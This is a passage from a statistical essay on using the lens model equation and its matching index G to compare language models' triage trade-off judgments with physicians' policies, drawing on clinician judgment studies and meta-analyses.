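Here s is the standard deviation of a judge's predicted probabilities divided by that of the judge's actual choices, and u is the same ratio with residuals in place of predicted probabilities. They replace R and √(1 − R²). C₁ is the correlation between the expert's and the model's residuals, C₂ is the correlation between the expert's predicted probabilities and the model's residuals, and C₃ is the correlation between the model's predicted probabilities and the expert's residuals.

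Yang and colleagues used this four-term equation in their study of nurses, with patients' outcomes in place of the expert. In their logistic model of the outcomes, s² + u² was 1.009, close to the exact 1 of a linear regression. Multiplying their average values for the written cases gives about 0.47 for the term containing G, 0.04 for the term containing C₃, and 0.01 or less for each of the other two.

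The cross terms can be larger if the researcher rounds each predicted probability to a yes or a no. Robert Hamm noticed that the lens model "did not 'add up'" for categorical data and reported a test in the Brunswik Society newsletter. He used data on 240 people's intentions to get screened for prostate cancer and whether they had been screened. The cross terms were negligible with predicted probabilities but clearly negative with rounded predictions, and G was lower with rounding. Rounding a probability of 0.6 up to 1 makes the residual −1 if the person answers no and 0 if they answer yes, so high predictions tend to go with negative residuals. Each judgment came from a different person, so the test shows how the arithmetic behaves but doesn't describe any individual's policy.

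Hamm and Yang (2016), in *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria*, compared four versions of the equation on the nurses' data:

- **Linear:** least squares for both the nurses' yes-or-no judgments and the outcomes.
- **Logistic:** logistic regression for both.
- **Confidence-adjusted:** least squares for both, after using the nurses' confidence ratings to turn their yes-or-no judgments into graded ones.
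- **Hybrid:** least squares for the confidence-adjusted judgments and logistic regression for the outcomes.

The logistic version explained the largest share of the nurses' accuracy and the linear version the smallest. All four versions gave similar results for the difference between written cases and the mannequin. But for up to a quarter of the nurses, the attribute with the most weight depended on the version used. That is a serious problem for reporting that a particular judge puts pain first, even if it hardly affects group averages.

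Some of the logistic version's advantage may come from overfitting, which is a greater risk when there are few cases and their attributes are correlated. For the typical nurse, s was 0.999 on the written cases, although the correlation between answers to repeated cases was only 0.78. An equation that captured only the stable part of the judgments could reach about √0.78 = 0.88, so the fitted equations probably also fit some noise. In a summary for the Brunswik Society (2022), Hamm and Yang call the gains from the more general equation "rather small", but recommend trying it when there are enough cases and the attributes aren't highly correlated.

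The general equation also applies when one judge gives ratings and another makes choices, or when a single judge does both. Jason Beckstead, who describes the single-judge version for the Brunswik Society, applied it to clinicians who rated patients' risk and decided whether to act on it. Some clinicians' decisions followed their ratings much more closely than others' did, and this had little or no relation to how accurately they judged risk. A clinician's ratings may therefore be a poor substitute for that clinician's choices.

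In the triage set, single choices make even a correct equation look weak. The expert from the earlier example follows a weighted sum exactly, with logistic noise, and Model A has the same relative weights with less noise. If each judges the 162 trade-off pairs once, the expected values are:

r_a = G s_m s_x = 0.98 × 0.74 × 0.49 = 0.35

The cross terms are zero here because the probabilities are the true ones. The expert's fit is only 0.49 because many of these pairs are close calls, where the expert is nearly as likely to choose one option as the other. Retest data would show this, since the expert's reliability on these pairs is 0.24. The square root of 0.24 is 0.49, which equals the fit, so the equation already accounts for everything stable in the expert's choices.

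G is slightly below 1 even though the two judges make the same trade-offs. Model A's probabilities level off near 0 and 1 sooner than the expert's do, so the two sets don't form a straight line when plotted against each other. Correlating the predicted log-odds instead gives a G of exactly 1. This version of G is a better measure of whether the weights match, but it can't be used in the equation for r_a.

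Using Model A's choice probabilities instead of its single answers removes the noise in its responses and raises its agreement with the expert from 0.35 to 0.48. No model could score above 0.49 against the expert's single choices.

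## When the matching index gives the wrong answer

The matching index, G, reduces two sets of weights to a single number, which also depends on the choice of pairs, the number of answers and the attributes in the equation. G can therefore be high for judges with different values and low for judges with the same values.

### Different weights, similar judgments

Suppose one judge gives risk, pain and waiting time weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per design step, and another weights all three equally. To the first judge risk matters two and a half times as much as waiting, while the second makes no distinction. If the attributes are uncorrelated and equally spread,

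G = (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) / (√0.38 × √3) = 0.94

If every pair of attributes correlates at 0.5, G rises to 0.98. Patients who are high on one attribute then tend to be high on the others, so they score higher under either set of weights.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed how far this insensitivity goes. An improper model is one whose weights were not chosen to best fit the outcome. Dawes and Corrigan built 10,000 such models for each of five prediction tasks. They fixed the direction of each attribute's effect but drew the sizes of the weights at random. In one task, 80 students predicted other students' first-year graduate grades from ten facts about them. Their predictions correlated 0.33 on average with the real grades. The correlation was 0.50 for equations fitted to the predictions, 0.51 for random weights and 0.60 for equal weights.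 Dawes attributes this to a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions.

This helps anyone who wants to predict grades without knowing the right weights, but it makes values harder to compare, because the researcher wants to know the weights and the judgments barely depend on them. Dawes's random weights also provide a baseline for G. With three attributes, a random policy rescaled to length 1 has an average weight of 0.5 on each. The expert from the earlier example, whose coefficients were 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, has rescaled weights of 0.80, 0.53 and 0.27. Over all 351 triage pairs, random weights would therefore have an average G with the expert of 0.5 × (0.80 + 0.53 + 0.27) = 0.80. Model B scored 0.79, so its G is no evidence that it shares anything with the expert beyond favoring patients with more risk, more pain and a longer wait.

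Even that much may be missing. Replace waiting time with age, and suppose that one judge has weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 while the other has 0.8, 0.4 and −0.3. The first favors older patients and the second younger ones. With uncorrelated attributes,

G = (0.64 + 0.16 − 0.09) / 0.89 = 0.80

Yet these two judges favor opposite patients in every pair that differs only in age. Dawes gives a similar example. The formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, although they rank the two attributes in opposite order of importance.

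A difference in weights can matter even when two judges nearly always choose the same patient, though it hardly matters in routine cases. If the differences between options follow a bell curve and both judges apply their weights consistently, they choose differently in a share arccos(G)/180° of pairs, which is about 11% at a G of 0.94 and 20% at 0.80. Those pairs are also the ones in which values conflict. Dawes notes that in the Denver case only eight bullets were not inferior to some other bullet when stopping power and harm were considered together, and that any weighting would have picked one of the eight. Choosing among those eight still meant deciding how much injury to accept for how much stopping power.

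Trade-off pairs help distinguish judges with different weights. Dawes reports that different weightings seem to give similar results as long as the attributes aren't negatively correlated, and selecting trade-offs makes them negatively correlated. For the judge with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the judge with equal weights, G falls from 0.94 over all the triage pairs to 0.78 over the 162 trade-offs.

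The researcher should also report the weights themselves, with their margins of error. They are easy to leave out because, as *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* points out, the individual weights are not part of the lens model equation. A list of critical pairs, on which the two fitted policies favor different patients, shows where the policies differ. The two judges above have 10 critical pairs among the 162 trade-offs, and one judge's policy gives a tie on another 66. In pair 2 from the earlier table, which is critical, patient A has four percentage points more risk and patient B has waited six days longer. The first judge picks A, since 0.5 is more than 2 × 0.2, and the equal-weight judge picks B. A physician can say which answer seems right for this pair, which is hard to do with a G of 0.94. The researcher should also check the judges' actual answers to the critical pairs,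 because the fitted policies may predict a disagreement that never happens.

### Inconsistency that looks like different weights

Random errors in a judge's answers don't change the judge's true policy, so they don't change the true G. But the researcher has to estimate the policy from those answers, and the errors make the estimated weights less accurate. When there are few cases, this lowers the estimated G.

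To approximate the size of the bias, suppose there are k uncorrelated attributes on a common scale, n cases, and an expert whose policy we know exactly. Let L be the length of the judge's true weight vector and σ² the variance of the random part of its answers.

- Least squares estimates each weight with an error variance of about σ²/n.
- The k errors together add about kσ²/n to the squared length of the estimated weights.
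- The errors are as likely to point toward the expert's policy as away from it, so on average they add nothing to the overlap between the two policies.

The overlap stays the same while the length grows, so G shrinks by the ratio of the true length to the inflated one:

expected G ≈ G × L / √(L² + kσ²/n)

For uncorrelated attributes on a common scale, R² = L² / (L² + σ²), so we can replace σ² and L with the judge's true linear fit:

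expected G ≈ G / √(1 + (k/n) × (1 − R²)/R²)

With eight attributes, 30 cases and a true G of 0.95, the expected G is 0.95 / √1.474 = 0.78 for a judge with a true R of 0.60, and 0.94 for a judge with an R of 0.95. The two judges match the expert equally well, but the less consistent one seems to have different values.

| Cases | Expected G if R = 0.60 | Expected G if R = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
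| 80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 160 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The first judge's linear fit is also misleading, but it is too high rather than too low. With eight weights and only 30 cases, the regression fits some of the noise, so R comes out at about 0.73 instead of 0.60. The product of G and R is still right (0.78 × 0.73 and 0.95 × 0.60 both give 0.57), so the overall agreement doesn't reveal the errors. The lens model equation is supposed to separate differences in priorities from inconsistency, but here the researcher would conclude that the judge is fairly consistent and has somewhat different priorities, when the judge actually has nearly the expert's priorities and applies them erratically.

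If the expert's policy also has to be estimated, G shrinks a second time. With an R_x of 0.80 and the same 30 cases, the expected values drop to 0.73 and 0.87.

This bias may have affected published results. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average G of 0.88 in tasks with two or three attributes and 0.71 in tasks with more, and concluded that people match the environment less well when there are many attributes. But in about a quarter of their tasks, each person made at most 25 judgments. With 25 cases and an R of 0.80 on both sides, two identical policies have an expected G of about 0.96 with two attributes and 0.85 with eight. Estimation error could therefore explain some of the drop, though probably not all of it.

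The simplest remedy is to collect more cases. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per attribute to predict new cases better than equal weights do, well above Cooksey's rule of 5 to 10. For eight attributes, Dawes's figure comes to 120 to 160 cases. For a language model, averaging repeated answers also works. If the inconsistent judge's errors are random, averaging ten answers per pair would raise the expected G from 0.78 to 0.93 with 30 cases.

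A physician can't answer each pair ten times, and in the triage study the expert's linear fit on single choices was only 0.49. Even a model with exactly the same policy would have an expected G of about 0.97 with this expert over 130 pairs, and 0.87 over 30. The researcher can find the range of G to expect from a matching policy by simulating judges who share the expert's weights and running the whole analysis on them. If a tenth of the simulated judges score below 0.90, a G of 0.90 is little evidence that the model's policy differs from the expert's.

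Another remedy is to fit all the judges together. *Hierarchical Extension of the Brunswik Lens Model*, a 2024 conference talk by Leipold, Schnuerch and Bröder, examined studies in which people judge how likely they are to remember an item they have just learned. The usual method fits a separate regression for each person. A hierarchical model assumes that people's weights vary around a group average and pulls each person's estimates toward that average, most strongly when that person's data are noisy. In simulations, the hierarchical model recovered the true G more accurately. When Leipold and colleagues reanalyzed five real datasets, the two methods gave different results mainly because of this pull. They take this as a sign that the usual method overfits and underestimates G, and that people know more about their own memory than researchers had thought.

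This remedy suits a panel of physicians better than a single physician, who has no group whose answers can help estimate the weights. It can also hide the differences the researcher is looking for, because it pulls a judge with few answers toward the average even if that judge's values are unusual. If the language model is pooled with the physicians, the method moves their weights closer together and raises G partly by assumption. It is safer to estimate the language model's weights separately and pool only the physicians.

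### Missing attributes and interactions

More cases don't help if the equation leaves out an attribute that the model uses. Suppose the expert gives risk and pain weights of 0.6 each and ignores age. The model has the same weights on risk and pain, but also a weight of −0.6 on age, so it favors younger patients. The equation omits age, which correlates at 0.5 with risk and not at all with pain.

Part of age's effect therefore shows up in the model's fitted weight on risk, which is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, while its weight on pain is still 0.6. G comes out at 0.95, although the true value with age included is 0.75. A reader of the fitted weights would also conclude that the model gives medical risk half as much weight as the expert does, when it gives risk the same weight and also favors younger patients.

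Omitting an attribute can also make G too low. Suppose the attributes are uncorrelated, and the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 for one judge and 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 for the other. The true G is 0.73. If the equation omits the third attribute, on which the judges agree, the estimated G falls to 0.47.

Getting the shape of an effect wrong causes similar trouble. One judge might treat risks of 2% and 6% alike and respond only at 10%, while another responds half as strongly to each step, from 2% to 6% and from 6% to 10%. Over all the triage pairs, a straight-line fit gives both judges the same weight on risk, so their G is 1.00 even though only the second distinguishes 2% from 6%. G can also miss shared interactions. If the physician and the model both make an exception for a newborn with heart valve disease, G doesn't reflect that agreement when the equation leaves the exception out.

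The preprint *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy* extends the hierarchical approach and tests it on these problems. In its simulations, fitting a separate regression for each person could severely bias conclusions about G. The hierarchical estimates were much more accurate than the separate regressions when the equation omitted attributes or interactions or had the wrong curve for an effect. The choice of method also mattered in two reanalyses of real data, one on judgments about memory and the other on judgments of how healthy foods are.

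The researcher still can't tell from a better estimate of G which attribute is missing. To find it, the researcher can record everything that varies in the case descriptions, including details that seem irrelevant, and check whether the residuals vary with any of them. If the language model's judgments tend to favor the younger patient more than the equation predicts, age belongs in the equation. This search is manageable when the researcher wrote the vignettes, but with real patient records the list of candidate attributes could be very long.

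### Rules that look like weights

A judge may not be trading attributes off at all. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, review evidence that people struggle to apply a weighted sum once there are more than about three attributes, and that they find trade-offs hard both intellectually and emotionally. They often fall back on simpler rules. Hogarth and Karelaia compared four, each choosing between two options described by three attributes:

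- **Single variable:** pick the option that is better on the most important attribute.
- **Take-the-best:** check the attributes in order of importance and decide on the first one that clearly separates the options.
- **Confirmation:** pick the option that is better on at least two of the three attributes.
- **Equal weights:** add up the attributes and pick the higher total.

The simulation covered 5,000 choices in each of 16 environments, which differed in how strongly the attributes correlated and how well they predicted the right answer. Any two of the rules made the same choice 70% to 92% of the time, and confirmation and equal weights matched most often. Agreement rose when the attributes were more strongly correlated, but the predictability of the right answer hardly affected it. So even if equal weights predict 90% of a judge's choices, a researcher can't conclude that the judge adds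 up the attribute values.

The imitation can even be perfect, as with the earlier model that decides on risk and uses pain, then waiting time, only to break ties. A linear regression on its choices in all 351 triage pairs gives weights in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, which reproduce every choice. The weights imply that 2.25 extra points of pain would make up for one percentage point of risk, but for this model no amount of pain would. The triage set can't reveal this because its smallest nonzero gap in risk is four percentage points, which would take nine points of pain to offset, and its largest gap in pain is six.

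The false exchange rate matters because it would be used to predict choices outside the set, and because it misstates the model's values. A model that gives pain a small weight can still put a patient in agony first when the risks are close, but this model lets pain decide only when the risks are equal.

Real judges can be just as hard to tell apart. In *Fast and frugal versus regression models of human judgement*, Dhami and Harries (2001) described physicians' judgments with both a regression and a rule of the take-the-best type, which considers attributes one at a time and lets none compensate for another. The two fitted equally well. Both indicated that the physicians used few attributes, disagreed with one another, and described their own use of attributes inaccurately. Dhami and Harries preferred the rule, partly because they found it more psychologically plausible and partly because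 it was easier to explain to physicians. Neither reason establishes which one the physicians followed. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* criticizes lens-model research more broadly, arguing that its regressions shifted attention from the process of judgment to the results of judgment.

Closer pairs, such as a 7% risk against a 6% risk with much more pain, can at least show whether a judge makes trade-offs. This test is easy to run on a language model, and it is worth running on any model whose choices seem to depend on one attribute, as two DeepSeek models' kidney choices seemed to depend on age.

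It also helps to compare the rule and the equation on pairs where their predictions differ. The risk-first rule and the expert's weighted sum favor different patients on only 16 of the 162 trade-offs, so overall accuracy on held-out pairs would mostly reflect cases that can't distinguish them.

### What the residual correlation can reveal

The residual correlation, C, can reveal these errors only when both judges respond to the same information missing from the equations. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.03 when researchers gave people the attribute values and 0.13 when people had to work them out for themselves. They infer that people in the second situation were using information the researchers had left out of the equation. C was also higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03), which is consistent with experts noticing more than researchers list, although the two groups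 also faced different tasks.

A positive C doesn't show what the judges' models leave out. It could be a sensible exception that both judges make for newborns, or a shared habit of picking whichever patient is listed first.

A C of zero is even less informative. The risk-first model would have a C of zero with any expert whose departures from a weighted sum are purely random. C can also be zero when two omissions cancel out, for example if both judges favor patients with small children but one favors older patients and the other younger ones.

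A negative C deserves attention because it can be the only sign of a conflict of values. The two judges from the earlier example share weights of 0.8 and 0.4, but one weights age at 0.3 and the other at −0.3. If the researcher leaves age out of the equation, G is a perfect 1.00. If both judges are perfectly consistent, C is −1 and the conflict is obvious. But if each has a retest reliability of 0.73, noise shrinks C to −0.21. With 30 pairs, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.36, so the researcher would probably dismiss this C and report that the two judges weigh everything alike. With 130 pairs, the margin is about 0.17, and the conflict would be just detectable.

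The gap between a judge's retest reliability and R² is a better warning, because it doesn't depend on the other judge. The researcher can then take the twenty or so pairs where the model's averaged answers differ most from its fitted policy and ask a clinician what those pairs have in common.

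## Setting the expert standard in the light of clinician studies

The expert standard for a language model could be one physician, a panel, a written guideline, or an equation fitted to someone's past choices. Studies of clinicians show how each works in practice, although most measured whether clinicians predicted an outcome correctly, not whether they shared anyone's values.

### Two meta-analyses of human judgment

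The larger meta-analysis, by Karelaia and Hogarth, covers 259 tasks from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. On average, 19 people did each task and made 88 judgments each. These figures and the averages below are from the 2007 working paper. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) were more selective in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which covers 49 tasks from 31 studies. They left out studies that gave people feedback or a chance to learn, because physicians often never find out whether they were right. Ten of their tasks were medical, and only experts took part in those.

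| | All tasks (Karelaia and Hogarth) | Medicine (Kaufmann and colleagues) | Medicine, corrected for measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the standard (r_a) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Matching index (G) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Linear fit of the judge (R_m) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Linear fit of the standard (R_x) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The standard was usually a measured outcome, such as how long a patient survived. A weighted sum fitted physicians' answers about as well as other people's, so physicians' lower agreement came from a lower G and from outcomes that were harder to predict. Much of the gap between the two meta-analyses probably comes from which studies each one included. Most of Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks let people practice, and average agreement in those was 0.60. In the rest it was 0.44, close to the medical figure.

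Karelaia and Hogarth also found a correlation of 0.42 between G and R_m, and concluded that people who match the outcome's weights better are also more consistent. But each data point is an average over everyone who did a task, so the correlation shows that tasks with a high G tend to have a high R_m. That could be true even if the two were unrelated among the people doing any one task. Estimation error could also produce some of the correlation, since inconsistent answers lower the estimated G when there are few cases. We can't infer from this result that a highly repeatable language model probably shares the expert's weights.

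Their findings on learning suggest an experiment with language models. People improved more when researchers told them how the attributes related to the outcome, but there was no evidence that seeing the right answer after each case helped. Kohane's 100 example decisions resemble the second kind of feedback. Nobody knows whether models learn as people do, but a researcher could test whether stating the physician's weights in the prompt raises G more than listing example decisions does.

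### Should G be corrected for measurement error?

The two figures for G in medicine, 0.61 and 0.82, support quite different conclusions about how well physicians weigh the evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues got the higher figure by using a standard correction, which divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. They assumed a retest reliability of 0.73, the average in an earlier review, when a medical study didn't report how reliable its physicians were.

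This correction makes sense for r_a, which compares two sets of actual answers. G compares the predictions of two equations, and most of the noise in the answers never gets into those predictions. Suppose C is zero, and write ρ_m and ρ_x for the retest reliabilities of the judge and the standard. Dividing both sides of the lens model equation by √(ρ_m ρ_x) gives

r_a / √(ρ_m ρ_x) = G × (R_m / √ρ_m) × (R_x / √ρ_x)

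The left side of the equation is the corrected agreement. On the right side, the correction applies only to the two linear fits and leaves G unchanged. Correcting G as well would count the same noise twice.

The published corrected medical values of G, R_m and R_x multiply to 0.82 × 0.96 × 0.92 = 0.72, but the corrected agreement is 0.53. C would have to be about −1.8 to explain the difference, and no correlation can be below −1. Averages over several tasks don't have to satisfy the equation exactly, but the uncorrected averages come much closer (0.61 × 0.81 × 0.67 = 0.33, against 0.40).

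G needs some correction for the downward bias from having few cases per attribute, but retest reliability doesn't measure that bias. With the average linear fits for medicine, the earlier formula, applied to both sides, gives an upward correction of about 34% for a study with 8 attributes and 20 cases, which happens to be the size of Kaufmann and colleagues' correction. But nearly half of their medical judges came from a single study with 32 attributes and 440 patients, for which the formula gives about 6%. The true average for medicine is therefore probably closer to 0.61 than to 0.82.

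In a comparison between a model and a physician, the same mistake would lead the researcher to dismiss a real difference in priorities as noise. If both had a retest reliability of 0.73, the correction would raise a G of 0.60 to 0.82.

Correcting the linear fit is easier to defend. Dividing 0.81 by √0.73 gives 0.95, which suggests that physicians' answers closely follow a weighted sum once noise is removed. Studies with few cases overstate the fit, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower.

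### The ceiling set by an inconsistent expert

Retest reliability also determines how closely any model could agree with the expert. If the expert's inconsistency is random, the highest possible agreement with a single set of the expert's answers is

maximum r_a = √ρ_x

For a physician with a retest reliability of 0.73, a model's agreement with the physician can reach at most 0.85. The model can agree with the physician more closely than the physician does on a retest, because the retest compares two noisy sets of answers and the model may add no noise of its own. The same is true of yes-or-no choices. A physician who gives their usual answer 87% of the time repeats an earlier answer only 77% of the time, but a model that always gave the physician's usual answer would match 87% of the time. A model that exceeds the physician's repeatability therefore doesn't necessarily have better judgment.

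Agreement is much easier to interpret when it is reported with its ceiling. An r_a of 0.60 is about 70% of the maximum for this physician. But the ceiling is uncertain because the reliability was estimated from only 30 repeated pairs. The 95% interval for the reliability ran from 0.50 to 0.86, which puts the ceiling between 0.71 and 0.93.

Researchers may also want to reuse an expert's answers months later, when a new model comes out. Kirwan and Currey's *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV* tested how stable such answers are. Seven rheumatologists judged whether each of 50 patients described on paper had improved or deteriorated, then judged the same patients again a year later. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.70, compared with 0.76 for duplicate cases within one occasion. A year's delay would thus lower the ceiling only from 0.87 to 0.84. Choices between patients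 may change faster than assessments of a disease, since the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues found drift over just a few sessions.

### One colleague or a guideline as the standard

Kohane compared three models with one physician. Laduca, Engel and Chovan (1988) used a similar design with human judges in *An Exploratory Study of Physicians' Clinical Judgment*. Thirteen physicians rated the severity of congestive heart failure in 30 patient profiles with five attributes, and the standard was a single physician's judgment. Kaufmann and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.62. If every physician had the typical reliability of 0.73, the stable parts of their judgments would correlate at 0.62 / 0.73 = 0.85, so noise could account for much of the disagreement.

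When only one person sets the standard, it is hard to tell whose policy is unusual. If all thirteen physicians had agreed poorly with the standard but well with one another, we would have suspected the standard first. Kohane's three models all agreed poorly with him, but we can't tell how typical his priorities were without other physicians' answers to the same pairs.

A guideline seems to avoid this problem because it reflects more than one person's judgment. Smith, Gilhooly and Walker (2003), in *Factors influencing prescribing decisions in the treatment of depression*, gave 20 case vignettes to 40 general practitioners (GPs) in the Grampian region of Scotland, fitted a policy to each GP's treatment decisions, and compared the combined policies with one derived from guidelines. Average agreement was 0.53. The duration of symptoms had more weight in the guideline policy. The GPs also gave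 weight to particular symptoms, such as suicidal thoughts and disturbed sleep, and to the patient's preferred treatment.

The GPs' policies varied considerably, but some of that variation must be estimation error, because each policy covered eight attributes and was estimated from only 20 cases. The GPs also prescribed antidepressants more often than the guidelines recommended. A correlation between ratings can miss this kind of difference, since adding the same amount to all of one judge's ratings leaves the correlation unchanged. Pairwise choices can miss it too, because they show which of two patients a judge would see first, but not whether the judge thinks either of them needs tomorrow's appointment.

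Clinicians may depart from a guideline for reasons other than ignorance of it. Smith, Walker and Gilhooly (2004), in *Clinical guidelines on depression*, interviewed 11 GPs who had taken part in this kind of vignette survey. The guidelines recommended antidepressants only if a patient had had four symptoms for at least two weeks. One GP objected to leaving someone miserable for another week when the diagnosis was already fairly certain. Others said they couldn't refer patients as recommended because the wait for a psychologist was 9 to 12 months. A low G between these GPs and the guideline could therefore reflect a lack of knowledge, a considered disagreement, or a shortage of psychologists.

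A guideline has the advantage of always giving the same answer for the same case, so noise in the standard doesn't limit agreement. But a rule that requires both four symptoms and a duration of two weeks is not a weighted sum, because extra symptoms can't make up for a shorter duration. Its linear fit will be below 1 even though the rule is perfectly consistent. Guidelines also rarely address the choice in the triage study, where two patients both need care and one has to wait.

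### Specialists who disagree with one another

Several studies of British rheumatologists show how poorly one physician can represent a specialty. *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I* describes a survey of 20% of them, whose opinions about the importance of every clinical measure differed widely. Because opinions may not match decisions, the researchers developed the "paper patients" that Kirwan and Currey later used. Assessments of paper patients correlated at 0.90 with assessments of the same patients seen in person.

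The 0.90 agreement across formats is reassuring for anyone who has to rely on written cases, but it is higher than the 0.76 that rheumatologists later achieved on duplicate paper patients. Individual judgments can't normally agree better across formats than within one, so the 0.90 may come from averaged judgments or from a more varied set of patients.

In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. III*, Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues then asked a random sample of 48 rheumatologists to judge the progress of 50 paper patients, using data from clinical trials. The specialists differed markedly, and some of their disagreements were clinically serious. In *Clinical judgement analysis*, Kirwan and colleagues examined the policies behind such judgments and found no single policy that rheumatologists shared. Some rheumatologists also applied their policies so inconsistently that they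 disagreed with colleagues whose policies were similar. Brehmer had found the same false disagreement in his experiments.

The most detailed published weights come from an Irish study of back pain. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018) sent 28 GPs a booklet describing 34 versions of a fictional 45-year-old man who had had back pain for five years. His history stayed the same, but his mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain varied. For each version, the GPs rated how severe his case was and how likely he was to become disabled.

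The GPs weighted the attributes differently when rating current severity than when predicting future disability. For severity, half gave the most weight to pain and 36% to mobility. For future disability, 39% gave the most weight to motivation, and the rest were spread over the other four attributes. One GP based 98% of the severity rating on pain but gave it only 22% of the weight in predicting disability, behind sleep and motivation. The researcher therefore has to ask the expert and the language model exactly the same question. A policy captured from judgments of who is sicker can't serve as the standard for who should go first, even if the physician and cases are the same.

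On future disability, the GPs also fell into two groups. The table shows each attribute's average share of the weight.

| | Mobility | Self-esteem | Sleep | Motivation | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine GPs | 41% | 7% | 6% | 10% | 37% |
| The other nineteen GPs | 6% | 28% | 18% | 39% | 8% |
| All 28 GPs | 18% | 21% | 14% | 30% | 17% |

If the attributes were uncorrelated, the average policies of the two groups would have a G of only 0.41. Dwyer and colleagues describe the GPs as less consistent about disability than about severity, partly because the average R² was lower (0.71 against 0.78). But they acknowledge that, without repeats among their 34 cases, they couldn't tell whether individual GPs were inconsistent or were responding to something the equation left out. The two groups are therefore evidence that GPs disagreed with each other, but not that individual GPs were inconsistent.

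### Pooling a panel

Averaging clinicians' policies can hide this disagreement. In the Irish study, the average policy gives every attribute at least 14% of the weight, which none of the 28 GPs did. With uncorrelated attributes, the average policy would have a G of 0.93 with the policy of the larger group and 0.71 with that of the smaller one. A model that matched the average perfectly would seem to match "Irish GPs" well while giving mobility and pain less than half the weight that nine of them did.

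Taking a majority vote on each pair can be worse, because the result may not correspond to any weights at all. Suppose three physicians are deciding between three patients from the triage set:

| | Risk | Pain | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 10% | 2 | 4 days |
| Patient B | 6% | 8 | 1 day |
| Patient C | 2% | 5 | 7 days |

Three physicians each rank options A, B and C. The first goes by risk alone and ranks them A, B, C. The second goes by pain and ranks them B, C, A. The third goes by waiting time and ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, but two of the three physicians prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's choices form a cycle. A language model with a stable policy can't match the majority on all three pairs, however sensible its weights are.

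Averaging fitted coefficients avoids cycles but gives the most decisive physicians the most influence, because each coefficient is a weight divided by that physician's noise. Suppose one physician has coefficients of 3.0 for risk and 1.0 for pain, and another has 0.5 and 1.5. Each favors a different attribute by three to one. The averages are 1.75 for risk and 1.25 for pain, so the pooled policy favors risk only because the first physician's choices are less noisy. Rescaling each physician's coefficients to length 1 before averaging gives the two attributes equal weight.

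Pooling works well if the physicians share the same weights and differ only through random error, because the errors largely cancel out. The researcher can check this by comparing each physician's retest reliability with the correlation between physicians. One pooled standard is reasonable if the two are about equal. If the correlation between physicians is much lower, as it seems to have been among the rheumatologists, pooling hides real disagreement. Physicians may be at least as divided on ethical dilemmas such as those in ValuePrism.

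The alternative is to keep the physicians separate. The researcher calculates the model's G with each physician, and every physician's G with each of the others. If the model's values fall within the range that the physicians have among themselves, its policy is no more unusual than a colleague's. Two adjustments make this comparison fairer:

- The researcher should fit the model's policy to the same number of answers as each physician's. Otherwise the model's weights will be more precise, which raises its G.
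- The report should include the model's lowest G as well as its average. A model that sits in the middle of the panel, like the Irish average, can have a higher average G than any physician while closely matching none of them.

### Replacing the expert with the expert's equation

A fitted equation applies the expert's weights consistently, which may make it a better target than the expert's raw choices. Karelaia and Hogarth's figures of 0.64 for people's equations and 0.55 for the people themselves seem to support this. Lewis Goldberg studied the same question for clinicians in 1970. Psychologists call using the equation in place of the person's own judgments bootstrapping (unrelated to the resampling method).

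The evidence that equations outperform the judges they model is much weaker for experienced physicians. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) calculated the gain from replacing judges with their equations in 52 tasks. The equations did better in 42 tasks, and the average gain in correlation with the standard was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices, 0.03 for experts, and 0.01 for medical experts, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.12 for the medical experts. When the standard was somebody's judgment, as it would be for value choices, the gain was 0.03, but this figure is based on only four tasks and has an interval from −0.19 to 0.25.

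Results varied across individual medical studies. Replacing Laduca's physicians with their equations would have raised agreement with the standard by 0.08, but replacing Smith's GPs with theirs would have lowered agreement with the guideline by 0.05. That drop can happen only if the GPs' departures from their own weights tended to follow the guideline. They may have partly applied its rule about symptoms and duration, which a weighted sum can't fully reproduce.

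Kaufmann and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis reports a far larger gain for medicine, 0.36, but it subtracts the physicians' uncorrected agreement (0.40) from the corrected agreement of their equations (0.76). Using the physicians' corrected agreement (0.53) reduces the gain to 0.23, which still depends on the doubtful correction of G.

Karelaia and Hogarth's findings could explain why equations fitted to physicians' judgments do so little better than the physicians. They found that equations have less of an advantage when judges are experienced and when judges have to work out the attribute values themselves. C was also higher in both situations. The triage study gives the judge every attribute value, which favors the equation, but the judge is an expert, which reduces the equation's advantage.

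All these studies used an external standard to decide whether the physician or the equation was right. Value choices have no such standard, so a reasonable test is whether the equation or the physician's earlier answer better predicts the same physician's next answer. The earlier answer correlates with the next one at ρ, the retest reliability, and the equation's prediction correlates with it at R, the linear fit, so the equation is the better predictor whenever R is greater than ρ.

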